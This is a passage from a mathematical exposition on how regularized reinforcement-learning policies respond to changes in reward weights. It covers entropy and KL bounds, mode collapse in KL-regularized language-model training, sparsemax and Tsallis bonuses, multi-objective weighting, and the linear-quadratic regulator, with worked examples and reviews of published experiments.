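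The next step bounds the effect on the probabilities. If the action values move in a direction v whose entries lie between −1 and 1, the probability of action a changes at the rate π(a)(v(a) − v̄)/τ, where v̄ is the average of v under the policy. The sum of the absolute rates is largest when every entry of v is 1 or −1. It then equals 4q(1 − q)/τ, where q is the total probability of the actions with entry 1, so it is at most 1/τ. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute changes, so it is at most G/(2τ). Substituting the bound on G completes the proof.

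At τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the constant is 5,000. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so the bound is uninformative for reward changes of 0.0002 or more.

No smaller constant would work for every problem. Suppose an agent chooses once between two loops, initially with equal probability, and stays in the chosen loop forever. If the reward rises by a small d in one loop and falls by d in the other, the choice probabilities change by almost exactly d/(2τ(1 − γ)). For most weights, however, the actual change is far smaller than the bound. At w = 1.9 and τ = 0.01, the traveller takes the right route about twice in a billion trips, and changing w by 0.01 makes no visible difference.

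Xu's theorem is about an agent whose combined reward is a weighted sum of the outputs of several reward models. In the theorem, the weights are fixed and the outputs change. The proof uses only the change in the combined reward, so the theorem also applies when a designer changes the weights.

Xu also looked for this sensitivity in practice, using a fine-tuned version of the multimodal model Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct. The training prompts covered safety, human values and general tasks, with a separate reward model for each class. Model-1 and Model-2 used the same prompts in the same proportions, but Model-2 had a slightly modified safety reward model. Model-3 used the same reward models as Model-1, but its training data excluded about 200 prompts that human annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal. Xu compared the models on safety and human-value benchmarks that differed from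 the training data. Both changes shifted performance substantially, which Xu takes as evidence that policies in such systems are very sensitive to their rewards and data.

These experiments do not test the theorem, because Xu reports neither the size of the reward changes nor the resulting changes in action probabilities. The training settings list no entropy bonus, only a small penalty on the KL divergence between the policy and a reference model. This penalty leads to the same bound, with its coefficient in place of τ. The coefficient was 0.001, so if we treat a whole response as one action, the constant is 500, and a reward change of 0.002 is enough to make the bound uninformative, since it then allows both large and small shifts in behavior. With one model per condition, the differences could also come partly from randomness in training, which Xu mentions as a source of variation between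 runs. Xu acknowledges that the theory still lacks systematic quantitative validation.

### How quickly the soft policy approaches the hard one

Outside the band, the soft policy should behave almost like the hard-optimal one, and a standard argument limits how much return it can lose. Suppose the soft policy maximizes return minus τ times its divergence from a reference policy π₀, which is equivalent to the usual entropy bonus when π₀ is uniform. It scores at least as high on this objective as a hard-optimal policy π* does, so its return falls short of the best possible by at most τ times the divergence of π* from π₀. For the two routes, the loss is at most 0.69τ.

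Müller and Çaycı (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, prove that for a fixed reward the loss shrinks much faster, like exp(−Δ/τ). Here Δ is the smallest advantage gap, the least an agent can lose by taking one non-optimal action and then acting optimally. They also prove a lower bound with the same exponent, so the rate is exact up to factors polynomial in 1/τ.

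Their proof treats t = 1/τ as time. As t increases, the soft policies follow a path on which the probability of each action changes at a rate equal to that probability times the action's advantage, which is how much more it returns than the policy does on average. Once the policy is close to optimal, an action that loses Δ has an advantage of about −Δ, so its probability decays like exp(−Δt). In the route example Δ is |4 − 2w|, which produces very different rates at different weights:

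| τ | Chance of the worse route, w = 1 | Loss of return, w = 1 | Chance of the worse route, w = 1.9 | Loss of return, w = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 1 × 10⁻⁸⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁸⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

As w approaches 2, Δ shrinks to zero, so the exponential rate becomes useless. However small τ is, a traveller with w = 2 − τ/2 takes the worse route 27% of the time. The soft policy converges to the hard one at every weight not on the wall, but not uniformly, since no single temperature makes the two policies close at all of these weights.

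The return does converge uniformly, because a wrong choice near the wall reduces it only slightly. The loss is largest about 0.64τ from the wall, where it is about 0.28τ. Müller and Çaycı's exponential rate is therefore the better guide for one fixed reward, but a designer who may choose any weight should expect a worst-case loss proportional to τ, as in the older bound.

Müller and Çaycı show that, as τ goes to zero, the soft policy approaches the optimal policy with the smallest divergence from the reference policy. At w = 2 both routes are optimal, so the limit depends on the reference policy. A uniform reference policy gives the even split already described, but if the reference policy goes left 80% of the time, so does the limiting policy. For any other w, the limiting policy always takes the better route, provided that the reference policy gives both routes some probability.

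### Duplicate routes move the wall

So far the soft policy has had even odds at w = 2, exactly where the hard-optimal policy switches. This happens because there is one route on each side. Suppose the right-hand route has three lanes, so that there are three near-identical trajectories, each with length 14 and risk 2. The chance of going left becomes

p = 1 / (1 + 3 exp((2w − 4)/τ)),

which equals one half at w = 2 − (τ log 3)/2, or about 1.45 at τ = 1. The hard-optimal policy still switches at w = 2, where the soft traveller now goes left only a quarter of the time.

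With n copies of one option, the even-odds point moves by τ log n / δ, and the band stays the same width. Three copies move the point by a quarter of the band's width, and 81 copies move it by the full width. Economists call this the red bus/blue bus problem, after an example in which painting half of a city's buses another colour seems to raise the share of commuters who travel by bus.

Duplicates matter more in long problems because their number can grow exponentially. Suppose the traveller who commits to one side of the river for 100 stages finds two equivalent lanes at each stage on the right. There are then 2¹⁰⁰ trajectories on the right and one on the left. The logarithm of the number on the right and the difference in risk both grow in proportion to the number of stages, so the even-odds point stays at 2 − 0.35τ however many stages there are. The band, however, narrows with each added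 stage.

At τ = 1, the traveller switches from left to right between w = 1.64 and w = 1.66. From w = 1.66 to w = 2, it almost always goes right, although the left side has the higher return. At w = 1.8, going right reduces the return by 40 units, but the random choice of lanes adds an entropy bonus of 69. A designer watching this agent would see an abrupt switch, much like the one under hard choice, at a weight that misrepresents the trade-off between length and risk.

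Lowering the temperature reduces the shift, but it also narrows the band. The designer can instead replace the entropy bonus with a KL penalty and choose a reference policy that corrects for duplicates. In the three-lane example, a reference policy that gives the left route a probability of 1/2 and each lane on the right 1/6 puts the even-odds point back at w = 2. This approach requires the designer to decide which trajectories count as duplicates.

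### Language models with a KL penalty

In language models trained by reinforcement learning, the reference policy is usually the model as it was before this training, which already finds some responses far more probable than others. If R(y) is the reward for a complete response y and β is the coefficient of the KL penalty, the optimal policy is

π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / ζ,

where ζ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The coefficient β acts as the temperature.

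GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that this optimal policy often concentrates on very few responses, so a loss of variety can be the correct solution to the training problem. They compare two responses through the ratio of their probabilities:

log(π(y₁)/π(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + (R(y₁) − R(y₂))/β.

If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and β is 0.001, a commonly used value, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better one more than 2.6 × 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. The probability of choosing one response over the other falls from 90% to 10% as the reward gap changes by 4.4β, or 0.0044. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a small adjustment to one weight can easily change the gap by more than this.

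The first term on the right moves the wall, as the duplicates did. Two responses are equally likely when

R(y₂) − R(y₁) = β(log π_ref(y₁) − log π_ref(y₂)).

GX-Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation in which one group of responses has reward 0.75 and a reference log probability of −4.05, and another has reward 1.0 and a reference log probability of −5.95. The formula predicts that the policy's preference will switch at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132, and in the simulation it switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. Changing the penalty can therefore move a policy across a wall even if every reward stays the same.

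At β = 0.001 the shift is small. A response that is a thousand times less likely than another under the reference policy becomes equally likely if its reward is only 0.007 higher. When two responses have equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities is the same as under the reference policy, whatever the value of β. Such ties are common when an automatic grader awards 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one.

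*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse (the concentration of a policy on a few outputs), since every action with a positive probability under the reference policy keeps a positive probability. The proof is correct, but that probability can be as small as 10⁻⁴³, and nobody would ever see a response that unlikely. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximizing expected return and describes the KL penalty as merely opposing it. Both accounts are compatible with the formula for the optimal policy. The penalty guarantees that the policy depends smoothly on the reward, but at a small β it neither preserves variety nor produces a band wide enough to notice.

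GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with about three billion parameters, on a request to produce 1 or 2 uniformly at random. Either answer earned a reward of 1 if correctly formatted, and anything else earned 0. They repeated the training with different random seeds and penalty coefficients. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up producing only one of the two numbers, usually 1, which the original model preferred.

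The formula for the optimal policy explains why training did not even out the two answers, but not why the model collapsed completely onto one. With equal rewards, the optimal policy keeps the original model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so it would almost always give the same answer only if the original model already did. The formula also doesn't explain why some runs settled on the less likely answer, so the training process must have contributed.

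GX-Chen and colleagues also tested a correction that gives less likely correct answers a bonus equal to β times their shortfall in reference log probability. This moves the even-odds point so that all sufficiently good answers are equally likely at the optimum. Many corrected runs produced 1 and 2 almost equally often and still learned the format.

They also examine a KL penalty with its two arguments swapped. Its optimal policy is βπ_ref(y)/(Λ − R(y)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. For two responses with equal reference probabilities, the band from 90% to 10% is 8.9β wide, about twice as wide as with the original order. Going from 99% to 1% takes 99β instead of 9.2β, because the probability of the worse response now falls roughly in inverse proportion to the reward gap. At β = 0.001, the 99% to 1% range still covers a change of only 0.1 in the reward gap.

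### What a wide band costs

If the traveller faces only one fork, a wide band reduces the expected return only slightly. A designer who wants the changeover to take ten steps of 0.1 needs a band of width 1 and therefore a temperature of about 0.45. The largest expected loss at any weight is then 0.13, compared with a return of about −18 on either route.

The drawback is greater when the same temperature also governs other decisions. For the traveller who commits to 100 stages, a band of width 1 requires τ ≈ 45. At this temperature, when a mistake would lower return by one unit, the agent would make it 49% of the time. The temperature that softens the choice between long-term plans therefore makes small corrections along the way almost random.

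In *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) study tasks where such corrections are essential. In their simplest example, an agent picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a good state, and any other number leads to a bad one. In the good state, the agent picks again and receives 1 if the number is between −0.1 and 0.1, and −20 otherwise. In the bad state, it receives −1 whatever number it picks. A hard-optimal agent picks a negative number and then one between −0.1 and 0.1.

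At τ = 1, the maximum-entropy objective favours the bad state. To act well in the good state, the agent must stay within an interval of length 0.2, while in the bad state it can use the full interval of length 2 without losing reward. The bad state's entropy is therefore higher by log 10, or about 2.3, which outweighs the good state's reward advantage of 2. The soft values are about −0.6 for the good state and −0.3 for the bad one. The boundary shifts as it did with duplicate routes, but here the shift depends on the size of the set of acceptable actions instead of the number of routes. The preference for the bad state disappears when τ falls below roughly 0.9.

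An exact maximum-entropy policy would still enter the good state a little over 40% of the time. Zhang and colleagues trained an agent whose policy draws its action from a bell curve, using soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used maximum-entropy algorithm. Training centered the curve on the middle of the wrong half, so an agent that always took the average action would enter the bad state every time. Training with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which leaves the entropy of later choices out of its values, led to the correct half.

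Zhang and colleagues also prove that the loss in return from maximizing entropy can be as large as the environment allows. They show how to add intermediate states to any problem with continuous actions so that the hard-optimal return stays the same but the maximum-entropy policy becomes as bad as the worst policy in the original problem. The construction requires freedom to choose the rewards and the sizes of the action intervals. With finitely many actions, the standard bound limits the loss to τ log|A|/(1 − γ), which can still be large when γ is close to 1.

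Their experiments compare SAC with PPO on simulated control tasks. SAC did worse at steering a fast vehicle along a path, flying a quadrotor by setting the speed of each rotor, and controlling a four-legged robot. SAC learned to control the quadrotor with simplified flight dynamics but always failed with realistic dynamics, while PPO succeeded. SAC did better on three other tasks: balancing a two-link arm, reaching a goal behind a wall, and making a one-legged robot hop. In those tasks, the randomness helped it avoid poor local solutions during training.

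Zhang and colleagues examined a state in which the vehicle was about to leave the path. The values without entropy were highest for a small region of actions that braked and steered back. The soft values were highest elsewhere, because states further from the path allowed more random behavior, and SAC steered away from the path.

SAC and PPO also differ in other ways, such as how they reuse past data, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of entropy. Zhang and colleagues came closer to isolating it by modifying SAC to learn values with and without entropy and to use the values without entropy wherever the two differed strongly. The modified agent brought the vehicle back onto its path and lifted the quadrotor in states where the original had failed. They do not propose it as a practical algorithm, because detecting where the two sets of values differ strongly requires comparing them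 across the whole range of actions, which is unrealistic with many action dimensions.

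## Regularizers that remove the jumps but keep flat regions

Shannon entropy removes both the jumps and the flat regions, while other bonuses remove only the jumps. With one of these, the traveller's probability of going right rises gradually near w = 2, but it is still 0 at low weights and 1 at high ones.

### Why a strictly concave bonus prevents jumps

Suppose an agent picks a point x from a closed, bounded convex set, such as the achievable set, to maximize w · x + τB(x), where B is a continuous bonus. B is strictly concave if its value halfway between any two different points is higher than the average of its values at those points. If B is strictly concave, two different points cannot both be optimal, because the point halfway between them would score higher than either.

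The optimal point changes continuously with the weights because it is unique. Take a sequence of weight vectors that approaches w, and the optimal point for each. Each optimal point scores at least as high as every rival at its own weights, and this comparison still holds in the limit, so any limit point of the optimal points must be optimal at w. Only one point is optimal at w, so the optimal points converge to it. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Herman and Yu, 2023) uses this argument for agents with several objectives. The argument fails for hard choice at a wall, where the optimal points can approach different corners depending on which side the weights come from.

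In reinforcement learning, the bonus usually depends on the action probabilities in each state. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a bonus strictly concave in these probabilities is also strictly concave in the occupancy measure. The optimal occupancy measure and its feature expectations are therefore unique and continuous in w.

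Strict concavity alone does not limit how fast behavior changes. If an agent picks x between −1 and 1 to maximize wx − τx⁴/4, the optimum near w = 0 is the cube root of w/τ, whose slope at w = 0 is infinite. A Lipschitz response requires strong concavity, meaning the bonus curves downward at least as sharply as some fixed parabola.

### The quadratic bonus as a projection

The simplest strongly concave bonus is −|x|²/2. Completing the square gives

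w · x − (τ/2)|x|² = |w|²/(2τ) − (τ/2)|x − w/τ|².

The first term on the right does not depend on x, so the agent chooses the point of the set closest to w/τ, which is the projection of w/τ onto the set. Projecting two points onto a convex set never moves them further apart, so the optimal x is Lipschitz in w with constant 1/τ.

Suppose an agent can collect one, both or neither of two parcels, and each feature is the probability of collecting one of them. The achievable set is a square with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Under hard choice, the agent collects a parcel whenever its weight is positive, so the four cells are quadrants that meet at the origin. With the quadratic bonus, it collects parcel i with probability wᵢ/τ, cut off at 0 and 1. It collects both with certainty only if both weights are at least τ, so the cell for (1, 1) is still a quadrant, but its tip has moved from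 the origin to (τ, τ), which is the corner (1, 1) when we measure weights in units of τ.

The same holds for any polytope. A corner v is the closest point to w/τ exactly when w/τ − v lies in v's cell under hard choice. Each corner's cell therefore keeps its shape but shifts so that its tip is at that corner.

Moving the cells apart opens gaps between them, where behavior changes continuously along the edges and faces of the polytope. If w₁ is between 0 and τ and w₂ is above τ, the agent always collects the second parcel and collects the first with probability w₁/τ, so it responds to w₁ but not to w₂. It responds to both only when both weights are between 0 and τ. The gaps between neighboring cells have a fixed width, but the cells are cones that widen without limit, so most large weight vectors still lie in a cell.

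### The sparse rule in the route example

We can apply the same bonus to the probabilities of a finite list of options. If option i has return Rᵢ, the agent maximizes

Σ pᵢRᵢ + (τ/2)(1 − Σ pᵢ²).

This bonus belongs to a family called Tsallis entropies. It is zero for a certain choice and largest for an even one. The optimal probabilities are the projection of R/τ onto the set of probability distributions, a rule that *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016) introduced as sparsemax:

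pᵢ = max(Rᵢ/τ − c, 0), where c makes the probabilities add up to 1.

For the two routes, the chance of going left is ½ + (2 − w)/τ, cut off at 0 and 1. At τ = 1 this is 2.5 − w between w = 1.5 and w = 2.5, and constant outside that range:

| w | Chance of going left, sparsemax | Chance of going left, Shannon entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
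| 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 2.50 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| 3.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |

*On Controllable Sparse Alternatives to Softmax* (2018) shows the same contrast in contour plots for two options. The contours of the Shannon rule cover the whole plane, while those of sparsemax lie in a narrow band, and on either side of the band one option is chosen with certainty.

The sparse response has kinks at 1.5 and 2.5, where a route enters or leaves the mixture. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) notes that sparsemax is differentiable only almost everywhere. The action probabilities and feature expectations are therefore Lipschitz in w but not smooth in the stricter sense.

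In exchange, the sparse traveller puts less probability on inferior options. At τ = 1 it never takes the compromise route of length 13 and risk 3, which the Shannon traveller takes up to 16% of the time. Duplicate routes also affect its choices less. If the right-hand route has n identical lanes, the even-odds point moves down by less than τ/4, however large n is, whereas with Shannon entropy it moves down by (τ log n)/2.

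That limit applies when the bonus depends on the probabilities of whole routes. If the agent receives a bonus at every step, the bonuses add up. The traveller commits to one side of the river for 100 stages, and the right side has two equivalent lanes at each stage. At τ = 1, the bonus on the right is 0.25 per stage, or 25 in total, compared with 69 for Shannon entropy. With this bonus, the traveller switches sides between w = 1.87 and w = 1.88, which is closer to the true wall at 2 but still almost a jump.

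### Which bonuses leave flat regions

If a traveller always goes left, moving a little probability to the right-hand route lowers the return in proportion to the amount moved and adds some bonus. The Shannon term −p log p has infinite slope at p = 0, so a small enough shift always raises the bonus by more than it lowers the return, however bad the route is. The quadratic bonus has a finite slope there, so a bad enough route gets no probability.

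Li, Yang and Zhang (2019), in *A Regularized Approach to Sparse Optimal Policy in Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a general condition for bonuses of the form τ Σ f(π(a|s)), where f is strictly concave. If the slope f′(p) goes to infinity as p approaches 0, the optimal policy gives every action a positive probability at every τ. If f′(0) is finite, the optimal policy gives some actions zero probability once τ is small enough. A finite slope alone does not guarantee zeros, because the policy approaches uniform as τ grows.

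Their optimality condition also tells us how large the flat regions are. A deterministic policy remains optimal exactly when every alternative action, taken once, would lower the value by at least

τ(f′(0) − f′(1)),

which is simply τ for the quadratic bonus. A deterministic policy earns no bonus, so these values are the ordinary unregularized ones and are linear in w. Under hard choice, the policy is optimal as long as no alternative action raises the value. The bonus replaces "does not raise" with "lowers by at least τ", which moves each wall inward, and the part of the cell that remains is the flat region. For a weight vector strictly inside a cell, a small enough τ therefore gives exactly the hard-optimal policy, which Shannon entropy only approaches. In the route example this happens once τ is at most |4 − 2w|.

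Other Tsallis entropies can leave smaller flat regions. Take f(p) = (p − p^q)/(2(q − 1)), which is the quadratic bonus when q = 2. The required loss is τq/(2(q − 1)), or 5.5τ at q = 1.1, so at τ = 1 the traveller uses both routes for every w between −0.75 and 4.75. Between those values the response is curved instead of straight, as *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (2019) observes for the equivalent family of rules. As q approaches 1, the flat regions move out to infinity and the bonus approaches half the Shannon entropy.

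Li and colleagues also prove that adding any positive amount of Shannon entropy to a sparse bonus removes the zero probabilities. But the response can still look flat to a designer. If the traveller with τ = 1 also receives 0.01 times the Shannon entropy, the chance of going right at w = 1 is only about exp(−100).

In principle, the difference matters for inferring rewards from behavior. Someone who knows that a traveller follows the sparse rule with τ = 1, and sees that it always goes left, learns only that w is at most 1.5. The result of Cao and colleagues recovers the reward up to changes that leave relative returns unchanged. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that this result depends on entropy regularization and generally fails for sparse bonuses. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) calls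 a differentiable regularizer "steep" if its gradient becomes unbounded as any action's probability approaches zero, and the recovery result holds for all steep regularizers.

A hard constraint can bring back flat regions even with Shannon entropy, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also point out. Suppose the Shannon traveller must keep the expected risk at or below 3. The traveller can then go left at most half the time, and goes left exactly half the time for every w below 2. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, with a strictly concave bonus, a constrained agent behaves like an unconstrained one with a modified reward. Here the constraint raises the effective weight on risk to 2 whenever the designer sets a smaller weight.

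### Experiments with sparse policies

Li and colleagues computed optimal policies for a grid world and for a randomly generated problem with 50 states and 10 actions. They compared Shannon entropy, the quadratic bonus, and two other bonuses, one built from a cosine and the other from an exponential function. At small τ, the optimal policies gave some actions zero probability under every bonus except Shannon entropy. In the random problem, the policies for the quadratic and exponential bonuses already gave every action positive probability when τ was just above 2, while the cosine policy still gave some actions zero probability.

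The slopes of the bonuses explain this order. If nine actions tie and a tenth is worse, the policy drops the tenth once its value is below the others by 0.05τ with the cosine bonus, 0.11τ with the quadratic one and 0.24τ with the exponential one. With only two actions, the policy drops the worse one at the smallest gap under the quadratic bonus, so the ranking of bonuses by sparsity depends on the problem.

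They also trained neural networks on four Atari games, testing three values of τ and comparing the bonuses, each at its best τ. Shannon entropy scored lowest in every game except Breakout, though it was the least sensitive to τ. On four simulated robots, the quadratic bonus did better than Shannon entropy at the same τ, and training with Shannon entropy failed to converge on two of the robots at τ = 1.

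The robot results are weak evidence about sparsity. The policies drew actions from a bell curve squashed into the allowed range. This gives every action in that range a positive density, so the quadratic bonus could not have helped by excluding actions. Equal values of τ also do not make the two bonuses equally strong. All these experiments kept the reward fixed, so they do not measure how behavior responds to reward weights.

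### Options missing from a reference policy

A KL penalty has infinite slope at zero probability only for options that have nonzero probability under the reference policy. The optimal policy is proportional to π_ref exp(R/β), so it is zero wherever π_ref is zero, whatever the reward.

Suppose a designer trains the traveller with the sparse rule at w = 1, uses the result as the reference policy, and then retrains at w = 3 with a KL penalty. The reference policy never goes right, so the new policy never does either. It goes left at every w and every β, so the map from weights to behavior is continuous but constant. If the reference policy instead went right once in a million trips, the traveller's behavior would depend on w again, and it would go right half the time at w ≈ 2 + 6.9β.

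Swapping the two arguments of the KL penalty removes this restriction. If the reference policy always goes left, the traveller goes left with certainty up to w = 2 + β/2, and with probability β/(2w − 4) above that.

### Repairing weighted sums on flat parts of the trade-off curve

Under hard choice, every mixture of the two routes is optimal at w = 2. Under the sparse rule at τ = 1, each mixture occurs at only one value of w, so the traveller's expected risk is 3.5 only at w = 1.75.

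Lu and colleagues study this repair in general. They prove that the achievable set is convex for stationary policies, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. Every efficient trade-off (one where no objective can improve without another getting worse) is therefore optimal for some weights. Many researchers had thought this set was not convex, and so blamed weighted sums for missing good trade-offs. Weighted sums can still miss trade-offs between corners, because these are optimal only for weights exactly on a wall, and the smallest numerical error leads to a corner instead.

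Their remedy adds a bonus, α times a strongly concave function of the action probabilities, to every component of the reward. They prove that each positive weight vector then has a single optimal vector of expected totals, that this vector varies continuously with the weights, and that every efficient vector is optimal for some weights. These totals include the bonus. When it is left out, the same policies may fall short of the original trade-off curve, as the Shannon traveller's does because it sometimes takes the compromise route. The theorem also allows many weight vectors to share one optimum, so it covers bonuses that leave flat regions.

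Lu and colleagues compared Shannon entropy with −Σp² in a problem with two states and two actions, and found that both bent the trade-off curve in much the same way. They used Shannon entropy in all their training experiments, partly because an algorithm can estimate it from sampled actions. An algorithm can also estimate −Σp² this way, since Σp² is the average probability of a sampled action. Li and colleagues had already estimated the quadratic bonus like this, although Lu and colleagues write that it can't be done.

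Their algorithm, CAPQL, extends SAC with networks that take the weights as input, so one policy serves many weight vectors. In the two-state problem, the output of a network trained without a bonus fluctuated around the corners and followed a continuous path between two of them where the true map jumps. With α = 0.1 most of the fluctuations disappeared, and with α = 0.5 the network matched the true map almost perfectly.

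Lu and colleagues then tested CAPQL on four simulated robots, with separate rewards for goals such as moving forward and saving effort. Averaged over ten random weight vectors and five training runs, it earned higher returns than three methods that optimize plain weighted sums. Two of these were at a disadvantage because they had to choose from a coarse grid of actions. The third used continuous actions and the same network settings as CAPQL, and its results varied far more between training runs. The tests measured returns, so they support the claim that a continuous map is easier to learn, but they don't show how gradually the robots' movements changed with the weights.

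They also varied α from 0.02 to 0.8 on the one-legged hopping robot. Larger values made training faster and more consistent, but at 0.8 the final return fell because the bonus had moved the optimal policy too far from the one that was optimal under the original rewards.

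## Continuous actions and the shape of the achievable feature set

A strictly concave bonus prevents jumps by curving the agent's objective. If the boundary of the achievable set is curved, a hard-optimal agent can respond gradually to changes in its weights without any bonus. With finitely many states and actions, the set is a polytope, so this cannot happen. Continuous actions make a curved boundary possible but don't guarantee one.

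### A geometric test

A hard-optimal agent picks the point of the achievable set that lies furthest in the direction w. The set is convex because the agent may randomize. If it is also closed and bounded, the shape of its boundary determines how the feature expectations respond to a change in w.

As in a polytope, behavior stays constant over a range of weights at a corner of the achievable feature set and jumps at a flat face. If every point on a line segment from a to b is optimal under w, then adding any small positive multiple of b − a to w moves the optimum to b or further in that direction, and subtracting it moves the optimum to a or beyond. Such a face can occur even when the agent steers freely, because there may still be two separate best paths around an obstacle.

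The set is strictly convex if its boundary contains no line segment. No two points can then tie for the optimum, and the limit argument for strictly concave bonuses shows that the optimum moves continuously with w. The converse also holds. Zălinescu (2013), in *Relations between the convexity of a set and the differentiability*, states the result in terms of the optimal value, which is differentiable at every nonzero w exactly when the set is strictly convex or a single point. Kinks in the optimal value therefore mark jumps in the feature expectations here too.

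A strictly convex set can still have corners. The overlap of two discs, for example, has two sharp tips joined by arcs. As the reward direction changes, the optimum stays at a tip over some ranges and moves along an arc over others, so the map has flat regions but no jumps. Chen and Wang (2026) likewise note in *Strategy-proof choice on strictly convex frontiers* that when a voting rule selects a point on a curved surface, the preferred point varies continuously with the direction a voter reports, but several directions can share one preferred point.

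For a Lipschitz response, the boundary must curve everywhere at least as sharply as a sphere of some radius R. More precisely, if x_p is the optimum under weights p, the ball of radius R that touches the boundary there from the inside of the tangent plane must contain the whole set. Abernethy, Lai and colleagues (2018), in *Faster Rates for Convex-Concave Games*, prove that the optima under any two nonzero weight vectors p and q then satisfy

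|x_p − x_q| ≤ 2R|p − q| / (|p| + |q|).

To prove the bound, note that x_q lies in the ball that touches at x_p, so |p||x_p − x_q|² ≤ 2R p · (x_p − x_q). Exchanging p and q gives |q||x_p − x_q|² ≤ 2R q · (x_q − x_p). Adding the two inequalities gives (|p| + |q|)|x_p − x_q|² ≤ 2R(p − q) · (x_p − x_q) ≤ 2R|p − q||x_p − x_q|. Dividing by |x_p − x_q| gives (|p| + |q|)|x_p − x_q| ≤ 2R|p − q|.

For weight vectors of length 1, the Lipschitz constant is R. No constant works near w = 0, because a tiny change there can reverse the direction of w. The response can also have infinite slope elsewhere if a strictly convex boundary is flatter at some point than any sphere, as with the quartic bonus.

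The test covers only the weights a designer uses. If all weights are positive, a flat face on the side of the set that no positive weight vector points to is harmless. The test also concerns feature expectations, so it does not rule out a jump between two actions with the same features. It does not apply directly to a nonconvex set, which can arise when a neural network cannot represent every policy.

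### Absolute and squared costs

Suppose an agent picks a single number u and pays one cost for its distance from 1 and another for its distance from 0. With absolute distances, the total cost is

w₁|u − 1| + w₂|u|.

The weighted cost w₁|u − 1| + w₂|u| is linear in u between 0 and 1, with slope w₂ − w₁, so the agent picks u = 1 when w₁ is larger and u = 0 when w₂ is larger. When w₁ = w₂, every u from 0 to 1 is optimal. The cost pairs (|u − 1|, |u|) for these values of u form the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), which is a flat face of the achievable set.

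With squared distances, the cost w₁(u − 1)² + w₂u² is a parabola whose lowest point is

u = w₁/(w₁ + w₂).

The action now moves smoothly from 0 to 1 as the weight shifts from w₂ to w₁. The pairs of costs form a curve from (1, 0) to (0, 1) through (¼, ¼), well below the straight segment between the endpoints. The curve's radius of curvature is 2 at the ends and about 0.71 in the middle, so for weight vectors of length 1 the features move at most twice as fast as the weights. Randomizing between two values of u would raise the expected squared costs.

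If the agent must also keep u at or below 0.5, the curve ends at (¼, ¼), which becomes a corner. The agent then picks u = 0.5 whenever w₁ is at least w₂. This limit brings back a flat region covering half of all positive weight directions, but it does not cause a jump.

Mixing the two kinds of cost has a similar effect. With cost w₁(u − 1)² + w₂|u|, the agent picks u = 1 − w₂/(2w₁) if this is positive, and 0 otherwise. The kink in the absolute value at 0 puts a corner in the achievable set. The table shows the optimal action for weights that sum to 1.

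| w₁ | Absolute costs | Squared costs | Squared costs, u ≤ 0.5 | Squared distance from 1, absolute distance from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| 0.51 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.88 |

All four agents have a continuous range of actions, so the differences come entirely from the costs. Restricting the agent to multiples of 0.1 confirms this. With squared costs, the agent picks the multiple nearest to w₁/(w₁ + w₂), so its behavior changes in ten small steps. With absolute costs, it still jumps directly from 0 to 1.

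### The linear-quadratic regulator

Engineers often model continuous control with a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, and the cost is quadratic in both. In a simple example, x is a vehicle's distance from the center of its lane, and the action u changes it to x′ = x + u. The cost of each step is x² + ru², where the weight r penalizes strong corrections.

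Suppose the lowest possible future cost from x is px² for some number p. The agent then minimizes ru² + p(x + u)², which gives u = −kx with k = p/(r + p). Substituting this action into the cost yields p² = p + r, so

p = (1 + √(1 + 4r))/2 and k = 1/p.

The number k is the feedback gain, the fraction of the distance that the vehicle corrects at each step. From a starting distance of 1, the gain also determines the two feature totals:

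| r | Gain k | Total of x² | Total of u² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 1/3 | 1.80 | 0.20 |
| 12 | 1/4 | 2.29 | 0.14 |

The gain falls steadily as r rises, without flat regions or jumps. The action at each state, the path and the feature totals therefore all vary smoothly with the weight, even though the agent does not randomize.

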